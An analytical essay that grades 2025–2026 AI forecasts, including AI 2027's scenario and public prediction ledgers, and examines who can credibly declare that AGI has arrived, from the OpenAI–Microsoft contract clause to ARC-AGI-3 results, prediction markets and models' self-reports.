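| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most but still far too low. His time horizon forecast, six hours by the end of 2026, was better. He may prove too optimistic about revenue, which he expected to reach $225 billion for the leading companies by the same date. Of the five formal forecasts he could score, three were correct within his stated range and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

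The largest error was in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an important unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof for one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September 2026, 21 months after the survey. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who expected it. In 2025 Schmidt predicted world-class AI mathematicians within a year, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

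Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Early in 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also projected test scores by adding percentage points when he should have multiplied. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in one year, equal progress in a later year takes it from 10% to 20%, not to 12%. (This stops working near 100%.) His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

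He found no large effect on GDP or employment, as he and most other forecasters had expected. Predicting no change over 18 months is usually safe, so this success counts for less than the failures do. The finding is also compatible with the surprise in revenue. A hundred billion dollars a year is less than a thousandth of the world economy, so AI companies can beat every sales forecast long before the effect shows up in national statistics.

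The rows in Todd's table are less independent than they look, and together they are closer to one surprise than to three. FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks all measure progress on problems whose answers a computer can check. A forecaster who underestimated that progress would have underestimated the results on all three.

### Forecasters who were about right

"Almost everyone" is also a slight overstatement. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the 2025 forecasts of 421 survey respondents, mostly followers of AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

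| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
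| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents' predictions were nearly exact for two tests, too low for two and too high for one. Their predictions on other matters were much worse. They underestimated revenue by almost half and expected far more public concern than there was. The starting figure for revenue was several months old, but Epoch AI calculates that a typical optimist would still have predicted only about $19 billion with the correct figure.

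Earlier surveys of researchers have a mixed record too. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 milestones and judged them "just right" overall. Researchers surveyed in 2022 expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay, but it did so within months.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explained that in January she had expected METR's longest 50% time horizon to be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours, and she decided her forecast was much too conservative. According to the AI Prophecy Index (2025), a site that tracks three forecasters, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in March. In November, METR's longest estimate was 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of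 tasks. At the current rate of growth, that would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, much closer to her January forecast than to the revised one.

### How the AI Futures Project graded its scenario

*AI 2027* described events month by month and gave numbers for many of them, so its authors can compare the scenario with what happened. They express the result as a pace, where 100% means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario and 50% means that they are taking twice as long.

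OpenAI, for example, was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI got there in October. About two and a half months of predicted progress took six months, a little over 40% of the predicted pace. The forecasters' own figure was 44%.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated, for each of 15 predictions, how fast progress had been as a percentage of the predicted pace. They grouped the predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave about 65%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and taking their median 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo rejected the higher figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which had grown roughly on schedule, and they cared more about what AI could do with it.

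By July 2026 new data had raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. It had also dropped some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. One of these was a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, when the best actual score was 74.5%. Removing a measure on which progress was slower than predicted raises the average, so part of the apparent improvement may come from dropping these predictions.

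To turn a pace into a date, the forecasters stretch the time between the scenario's publication and the predicted event:

new date = start + (predicted date − start) / pace

The calculation starts in April 2025 and takes the beginning of 2027 as the scenario's date for an Automated Coder. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those 1.75 years become 2.33 years, and the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

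| Pace | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 |
| 70% | October 2027 |
| 60% | March 2028 |

The formula assumes a constant pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the pace to fall because compute and research staff would grow more slowly. Allowing for this moved the start of their predicted takeoff, the climb from automated coding to superintelligence, from late 2027 to mid-2028.

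A pace below 100% can still be faster than the authors expected. Scott Alexander, one of them, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat *AI 2027* as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that he expected slower progress with about 80% probability. An author who thought in April 2025 that the Automated Coder would arrive in early 2030 was implicitly expecting a pace of about 37%, so 75% is faster than that author expected.

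The lowest score caused the most argument. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that the forecasters had given a score of only 17% to AI's effect on the speed of AI research, arguably the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that this figure was misleading because the group had since lowered its estimate of how large the effect had been in April 2025.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the scenario had AI's speed-up of research rising from 1.3 to 1.6, but the authors now believe it rose from 1.1 to 1.35. Measured from the original starting point of 1.3, it gained only 0.05 of the expected 0.3, or 17% of the predicted pace. The gain is 0.25, or 83% of that pace, when measured from the corrected starting point of 1.1. AI was less useful at both dates than the authors had believed, but it improved nearly as fast as they had predicted.

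Three months after the August grading, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress there as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. This had been their weakest measure and was now one of their strongest, though the evidence came from one report on one company.

The scenario's descriptions of events have a mixed record. Its authors consider the section on early 2026, which covered coding automation, very accurate. The section on mid-2026 predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and prioritize compute, which has not happened as far as they know. They also overestimated security at the leading companies. Their biggest numerical error was predicting a surge in public concern about AI, although Kokotajlo doubts that this has much to do with how fast AI improves.

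### What the public ledgers count

Several websites now keep score of AI predictions, and their rules for choosing and grading them strongly affect the results.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions marks each entry as either falsified or open, so it has no way to record forecasts that were correct or too late. A 60% forecast that one of OpenAI's models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025 was less than nine months too early, and would qualify for the archive. The typical researcher's forecast in the December 2024 survey was nearly three decades too late and would be left out.

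The archive also assigns deadlines to some predictions that had none. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, "either now or in the near future". The archive gives this prediction a deadline of 2021 and counts it as false.

In September 2026 the AI Forecast Ledger was tracking 11 forecasts and had settled five, one as a success and four as misses. The success was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Five results are too few to support much. Changing one miss to a success would double the score, and even if the five were a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anything from 1% to 72%. The sample is not random, because the site picks the "loudest" predictions. The list also changes over time, as it had 12 forecasts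 three weeks earlier.

One of the ledger's four misses depends heavily on the grading rule. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. The ledger grades this by whether demand for radiologists fell, but their number in the United States grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was clearly bad. But his prediction was about how well machines would perform, and hospitals can keep hiring radiologists even if software reads some scans better.

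The AI Prophecy Index has a larger sample, with 56 predictions by Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra. Its hit rate excludes unresolved predictions. This favours the forecasters while many deadlines are still ahead, because a prediction can count as correct early but can't count as wrong until its deadline passes. For example, a prediction that annual AI investment would reach $1 trillion by about 2027 already counts as correct.

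AI also helps write the index's verdicts, and some are generous. Aschenbrenner predicted that large technology companies would earn over $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. The index rates this prediction as confirmed by adding up all the cloud revenue of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, much of which is unrelated to AI.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades only Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of his main predictions as on track, one as wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade. It also states in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the grades later to suit a preferred conclusion.

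### Whether good benchmark forecasts mean good AGI forecasts

The forecasters who predicted 2025 accurately did not agree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected it later. The later group had a small advantage that could easily be chance. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still differ by decades on AGI because they disagree about what high scores lead to. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil's long timelines rest partly on doubts that benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

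A result favors one forecast over another only to the extent that it was more likely under that forecast. Suppose a test result had a 60% chance if AGI is coming in 2028 and a 50% chance if it is coming in 2045. Someone who first gave each date a 50% probability should then give 2028 only about 55%.

Alexander similarly wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For October 2025* (2025) that the first predictions in his own scenario had come true within weeks of their dates, but that they were mostly straightforward extrapolations of benchmark trends, so their success was weak evidence for the later ones. Those depend on AI taking over AI research, which no trend from early 2025 could show.

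A forecast can be on schedule when judged by tests, yet far ahead of what the same models do in ordinary work. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 104% of the pace in their original model, after they corrected an error in the published graph. Against the graph as published, the figure was 66%. But Naam calculates that the scenario's horizons were 111 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work, and 114 times as long as Google's.

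A forecast can also get most of its inputs right and still give the wrong date. Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's 2020 report, which a reader quoted under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that her estimates of developers' spending and of computing per dollar were close. But she had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years, the rate she assumed gives a fourfold gain, and the true rate gives a gain of more than 200-fold. This error made her dates too late, whereas Moravec, who was also right about hardware, had been too early.

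Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosive takeoff and people who expect slower, messier change will make similar predictions until very capable AI exists. Lifland disagreed. He expects useful evidence before then, but worries that it will be hard to interpret and that people will not change their minds. The most relevant forecasts to check are therefore those about how much AI speeds up research and how reliably it does real jobs. The two groups already disagree about both, and forecasters have found these quantities the hardest to measure.

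## Who has claimed the right to say that AGI has arrived

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI until someone decides that AGI exists, and no person or institution has general authority to decide. Companies, test designers, forecasting groups, betting markets and philosophers have given verdicts or proposed ways to reach one. For nearly seven years, part of a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft also depended on whether AGI had arrived.

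### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power and planned to raise it by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner (Willison, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, 2026). The licence would not cover anything OpenAI built after reaching AGI. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but a contract between companies with opposing interests needs a rule that both can apply.

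OpenAI gave the decision to its own board. Goldman (2024) quotes the rule in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*: "the board determines when we've attained AGI". Under the rule, Microsoft would have no licence to such a system, so it could lose its rights through a vote by OpenAI's directors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was one of the eight directors in July 2024. Goldman notes that the board had been very different before it briefly removed Altman in November 2023, so the decision could have depended on who was on the board at the time.

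In 2023 the two companies added a financial test, according to documents described by The Information. Under it, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft from losing access to the technology before recovering its investment. But profit is an unreliable measure of intelligence. A narrow system that was very good at placing advertisements might earn $100 billion, while a machine that matched people at everything might earn much less if competitors sold equally good ones cheaply. OpenAI could also have met the test before earning the full sum, because its systems only had to be able to generate it. Someone would have had to estimate future profits, and the two companies would have wanted opposite answers.

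The terms changed in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI the company made. OpenAI (2026) announced replacement terms six months later.

| What was at stake | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended at once |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
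| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

Microsoft had much less to lose from a declaration of AGI under the 2025 terms than under the original ones, because it would keep its licence to the AGI itself. But it still had a strong interest in the panel deciding that AGI had not arrived. OpenAI was paying it 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, a verdict of AGI would cost Microsoft $10 billion a year, of which it would recover at most $2.7 billion through its stake of about 27% in OpenAI.

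The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticised the arrangement because the companies had published no definition, no criteria and no names of panel members. In February 2026 the companies said that the "contractual definition of AGI" was unchanged, so one existed, but outsiders could not check a verdict against it. The announced terms provided for the panel to verify a declaration by OpenAI, but not to start an inquiry itself. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had meanwhile called claiming an AGI milestone for oneself "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and his OpenAI counterpart, Sam Altman, had said AGI was "not a super useful term".

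In April 2026 the companies replaced the AGI condition with fixed dates and a cap. OpenAI's payments now continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which both Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) take to mean that the AGI clause is gone. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue, and OpenAI became free to sell all its products through any cloud company. That freedom was commercially urgent for OpenAI because Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a deal with Amazon's cloud business, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the deal.

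### OpenAI's claim after the clause had gone

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman answered that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI's official launch posts listed test results and did not mention AGI.

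Five months earlier, a formal declaration would have required a panel and threatened Microsoft's payments. Once the companies dropped the clause, OpenAI could make the claim at no cost, and Microsoft's payments no longer depended on whether it was true.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Altman had recently said that declaring AGI would have no significance, though he also thought AGI was "sort of" here. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to both definitions OpenAI has used. She argued that what counts as "economically valuable" depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that "generally smarter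 than humans" doesn't specify which humans or at which tasks.

### Scales that AI companies wrote

Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published or circulated a scale for measuring progress towards AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) separates depth (how well a system performs) from breadth (how many kinds of task it can handle). Its levels are "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman", the last meaning that a system outperforms everyone across a wide range of tasks. Goldman reports that DeepMind's researchers thought no system had got beyond "emerging" in general ability. Anyone can apply the scale, but the result depends on which tasks they choose.

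DeepMind's 2026 framework is more informative than a single grade, but it sets no pass mark, so two people can accept every measurement and still disagree about whether a system is AGI.

In July 2024, OpenAI showed its staff a scale with five levels: chatbots, human-level problem solvers, agents, systems that help with invention, and systems that can do the work of a whole organisation. The scale does not mention AGI. Goldman suspected that the omission was deliberate, since it left the company free to announce AGI at whichever level suited it.

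The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues is stricter because it requires a full score, so strength in one ability, such as mathematics, can't make up for the lack of another. A model that can't store new long-term memories, as GPT-5 couldn't, can score at most 90%.

A full score might also exclude most people. If the pass mark in each of the ten domains were the median for educated adults, and the abilities were unrelated, only one in 1,024 of them would pass all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be higher, but a machine that passed every domain would still be more evenly capable than most of the people it was meant to match.

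### The ARC tests and the dispute over conditions

ARC Prize is a more credible judge than the companies because it has no model to sell and no contract that depends on its results, though its test makers have some professional interest in there being a next test. The foundation's recent tests lasted very different lengths of time.

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition and that the best score was 24%. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, in March 2026. In May, its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that those two leading models had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Four months later, Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with its earlier reasoning preserved.

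OpenAI had disputed the standard conditions in July, before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that GPT-5.6 Sol did badly partly because the official software did not retain the model's reasoning or compress long conversations. ARC Prize in effect replied by publishing both kinds of score. It still believes a future AGI should be able to win under the standard conditions, where a model gets only the notes it chose to keep. OpenAI has a fair point, since a person playing these games remembers her reasoning from one move to the next. But if companies choose the conditions for their own models, they can pick ones that make those models look better.

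News reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard software. The Next Web made the same mistake, according to its own article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which gives the correct comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%.

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". But Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average than the median person who completed that level. The foundation had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even when it solved a game.

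The foundation is now considering tests of recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. These would reveal a lot about AI. But the foundation defines AGI in terms of learning what people can learn, and most people would fail a test of open-ended innovation, so the new tests could depart from that definition.

### Why passing a test leads to a new test

In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported results from a version of the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person. Judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people, but few people concluded that AGI had arrived.

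There is some reason to doubt claims of AGI that rest on passing a test. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Ng recalls that programs in the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, fooled judges partly by imitating human typing errors. Chollet points out that a program can gain skill through practice alone, and this applies to any test. Ng adds that when the questions are fixed in advance, developers tune their models to them, at least indirectly.

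Test designers also choose tasks that current machines can't do, so they need new ones whenever a machine succeeds. Walsh told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. If he is right, failing such a test shows that a machine isn't AGI, but passing shows only that one known gap has closed. Replacing the test is reasonable if its designers warned beforehand that a pass wouldn't be enough, as ARC Prize did, but harder to defend if they had called a pass sufficient.

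In Ng's proposed "Turing-AGI Test", a human judge designs a work assignment lasting several days instead of using fixed questions. The AI or a skilled professional carries it out on an ordinary computer with a browser and video calls. The judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator, have it take calls and give it feedback as it works. The AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human. This would test learning on the job, which the Remote Labor Index mostly doesn't measure.

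Ng does not specify how many assignments an AI must pass, and the number could determine the result. Suppose an AI can do 80% of all remote jobs. It has an 80% chance of passing one assignment chosen at random, but only an 11% chance of passing ten in a row. If an AI can do 95% of jobs, judges would need 59 assignments to have a 95% chance of finding one it can't do. At three days each, the testing would take 177 days, with professionals doing the same work for comparison. A wealthy foundation could afford this, but the leading companies would probably release several new models before the judges had finished.

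Ng hopes every AI will fail at first, because he thinks this would reduce the hype and the risk of an investment bubble. He therefore cares about the result too, though he would let the judges choose the assignments.

### A named person, a vote and a market

Forecasters who need a yes or no answer sometimes hand the decision to one person. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, one question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Rose Hadshar and the institute published these median forecasts:

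| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (27–32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts (12–15 people) | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| Experts on AI (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Bostrom is well qualified, and using one judge avoids having to agree on a definition. But forecasters then have to predict his standards as well as the technology. He was born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 also needs a rule for what happens if he can no longer answer.

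A survey after the tournament suggests that forecasters expected Bostrom to be a lenient judge. In the survey, AGI meant cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. Experts gave this a 25% chance by 2070, whereas experts in the tournament had given a 45.5% chance that Bostrom would judge AGI to have arrived by 2050. Superforecasters gave 13% by 2070 in the survey and 20.5% by 2050 in the tournament. The comparison is imperfect because the survey had more respondents and did not reward accuracy, but differences in the sample are unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

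The institute's expert panel, LEAP, uses a majority vote instead. The result depends less on one person's views, but it does depend on who is on the panel. Suppose 60% of AI scientists and 45% of economists would vote that AGI exists. If the panel had equal numbers of each, 52.5% would vote yes. If it had twice as many economists as scientists, exactly 50% would vote yes, which is not a majority. Panelists also vote on whether an event they forecast has happened, although one vote among hundreds rarely changes the outcome.

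Prediction markets mostly wait for a company to announce AGI rather than judge the machines themselves. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* describes a market that pays out if any company officially and explicitly announces that it has "achieved", "attained", "reached" or "developed" AGI. Phrases such as "near-AGI" don't count. Traders put the chance of such an announcement at 64% before 2029 and 71% before 2030, while LEAP's experts gave AGI itself about a 20% chance by 2039.

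The two figures are compatible because a company can announce AGI whether or not it has built it. The market's price includes the chance that a minor start-up makes the claim for publicity. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* avoids that problem by counting only an announcement from OpenAI, and traders gave this a 44% chance before 2030. But this lets OpenAI, which wants to be believed, decide the outcome of the bet, and employees who know what it is about to announce would have an advantage. The rule can also be hard to apply. Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI but avoided calling this a formal declaration, so traders could reasonably disagree about whether it counted as an announcement.

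### The academic case that AGI is already here

The most careful claim that AGI has arrived came before Astra, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article by Chen, Belkin and colleagues published in Nature in February 2026. The article argues that language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. The four researchers, from philosophy, computer science and linguistics, compare AI with individual people. No person is an expert in everything, learns without mistakes or makes revolutionary discoveries on demand, so they think it is unfair to require this of a machine.

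They proposed three levels of evidence. The lowest includes adequate conversation and basic literacy, the next includes olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They held that the best models had reached the first two, and that this was more evidence than people demand before calling a stranger intelligent. They also argued that intelligence does not require a body, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose intelligence did not depend on his ability to move.

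Philosophers raised several objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Daniel Story pointed out that the article defines AGI as a system that can do almost all human cognitive tasks, then dismisses tasks involving movement as human-centred bias, though its definition was itself based on humans. Will Conner thought general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. He found the article too quick to reply that an oracle could be intelligent while only answering questions. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that the article moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two meant the same thing.

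Tim Maudlin argues against inferring intelligence from behaviour alone. In principle, a large enough table could hold a good answer to every possible typed message. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He concludes that it matters how an answer was produced. An answer's coming from a human brain is good evidence of intelligence, so it is fair to ask for more evidence when the answer comes from a machine that works differently.

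Maudlin's argument is strong on whether a machine has a mind like ours, but it has little bearing on forecasts of HLMI or full automation, which depend only on what work machines can do and at what cost. The ARC-AGI-3 results are a bigger problem for the article. Three months after the article appeared, models newer than those it assessed scored below 1% on games that ordinary people could solve. The testing software explains some of that failure, but probably not all, since Astra did far better than its predecessor with the same software.

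Unlike a company, these researchers published their criteria and evidence for anyone to dispute, and they had no product to promote. They also warned that the industry's standards for AGI tend to measure profitability instead of intelligence.

### The claims by Nvidia and Forrester

In 2026, three days after Astra's release, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "AGI has arrived". He gave no definition, but in March, when he had also declared that AGI was here, he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. No AI is known to have built such a company by itself, and the analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the idea is "a hypothetical" until one does.

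The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold it the chips that trained Astra. The AI critic Gary Marcus accused Huang of trying to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat".

Marcus has used demanding standards of his own. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, listed ten tasks meant to show what a well-educated adult can do. One is writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay, which hardly any well-educated adults can do. Others are much more ordinary, such as laughing at the right moments in a film. The economist Basil Halperin gave GPT-5.6 an everyday task, moving his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

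The research firm Forrester thinks critics like Marcus have moved the standard towards superintelligence. In September 2026, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judged Astra by criteria the firm had published 13 months earlier, which defined AGI as software that pursues goals on its own across different domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. Astra did best on tools, because it wrote its own software libraries while playing ARC's games. It barely passed on learning, because it lost what it had learned after each session. Forrester called collaboration "the thin leg", because current models can ask clarifying questions but don't build up shared knowledge with a colleague over months.

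Forrester published its criteria in advance, which was good practice and more than Huang or Brockman did. But its conclusion depends on a much weaker "stage one", which only requires a system to work within a specific domain under close supervision. A system can reach stage one without meeting Forrester's own definition, which requires it to act autonomously and across domains. Forrester also has a commercial interest, since the article ends by inviting clients to read the full report and book a session about their plans.

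Halperin would look for signs of AGI in interest rates. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. An economy growing 10% a year would have real rates near 10%. Real rates had risen three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on AI, but Astra's release hardly moved them. Economists at MIT found that long-term yields on US government bonds usually fell slightly around major model releases, which Halperin reads as disappointment.

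Bond traders have money at risk and no single company controls them, so they are harder to sway than most judges. But interest rates respond to many other things, and investors who feared AI might buy government bonds for safety, which would push rates down. Rates also would not reveal an AGI that was too expensive to affect growth. They are better evidence about whether investors expect an economic boom than about whether a machine with general intelligence exists.

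### Governments and international bodies

No government or international body has taken on the job of declaring AGI. The Next Web notes that AGI has no agreed definition, no independent test and no regulator to certify it. American officials looked at GPT-6 Astra before its release, but under a voluntary framework that does not give models official clearance, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). The European Commission can use its powers to evaluate a model only once the model is on the market.

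Regulators may have little reason to declare that AGI has arrived, because they can act on a specific danger without deciding whether a model is generally intelligent. OpenAI took this approach with Astra. The company classed the model as "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. Axios reports that OpenAI delayed the release for more safety tests after finding that Astra might reach this level, and limited access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

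## Whether an AGI would make its own existence known

An AGI might make its own arrival obvious, in which case nobody would need the authority to declare it. It is hard to find anyone who defends this idea in full, but parts of it are common. In *agi (disambiguation)*, a friend tells the essayist, "We'll know AGI when we see it". An op-ed, *'First Contact' with AGI*, suggests that a secret AGI might "reveal itself" through shifts in global power or technical advances with no apparent source. Tom's Guide's *Has AI exceeded human levels of intelligence?* describes AGI as forming goals "without the guiding hand of a human", which people would presumably notice.

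An AGI might announce itself, act on its own in ways nobody could miss, or change the world so much that nobody could doubt its existence. These are separate claims, and evidence against one need not count against the others.

### What a model's statements about itself are worth

The best reason to listen to the system is that it would be in a good position to know whether it was an AGI. A machine that matched people across cognitive work could read the competing definitions, set itself tasks, compare its results with human ones and report which definitions it met. It could also attempt far more tasks than any panel would have time to assign.

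A language model produces statements about itself in the same way as the rest of its text. Developers first train it on human writing, which includes many stories about thinking machines, and then train it further to give the answers they prefer. Either kind of training can lead a model to produce text claiming or denying that it has general intelligence, whatever its actual ability.

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published conversations with the company's language model LaMDA and said it was sentient. He compared it to "a 7-year-old, 8-year-old kid that happens to know physics". Google rejected his conclusion and later fired him. LaMDA called itself a person in the transcript, but only after Lemoine said he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. Soon afterwards the AI researcher Janelle Shane asked GPT-3, a similar model from OpenAI, what it was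 like to be a squirrel, and got an equally fluent answer.

Tom's Guide counts Lemoine's claim that LaMDA was sentient as an early claim of AGI, but sentience is the capacity to feel, which a machine could have or lack regardless of how many jobs it could do. LaMDA was far from meeting any definition of AGI based on work or cognitive range, so anyone who took its statements as an announcement of AGI would have been wrong.

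A model's denial that it is AGI is no more reliable than its claim to be AGI. DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot from 2022, with rules against pretending to be human or to have a body. A developer could similarly train a model to deny being AGI, and the model might keep denying it even once the denial was false. Most of the text about AI in a model's training data also describes older, weaker systems, so the model may underestimate its abilities even if no one trains it to deny being AGI.

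Suppose an AGI would answer "yes" 90% of the time when asked whether it was one, and a weaker model with similar training would answer "yes" 80% of the time. A person who had put the chance of AGI at 10% should then raise it to only about 11% after hearing a "yes". A "yes" would be much more informative if weaker models almost never gave it, but that depends on how the developer trains them.

In an informal exercise on the website *AGI and You*, eight models largely agreed about what AGI requires, but their ratings of their own closeness to it ranged from 5–10% for Kimi to 30–60% for Claude Sonnet. The models were of roughly the same generation and probably did not differ that much in ability, so much of the gap may reflect how their developers trained them to talk about themselves.

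Researchers get better results when they ask about single tasks. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large models could estimate quite well whether they knew the answer to a question, but that these estimates became less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of task. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. All the models were overconfident, though most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would complete. Several became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks.

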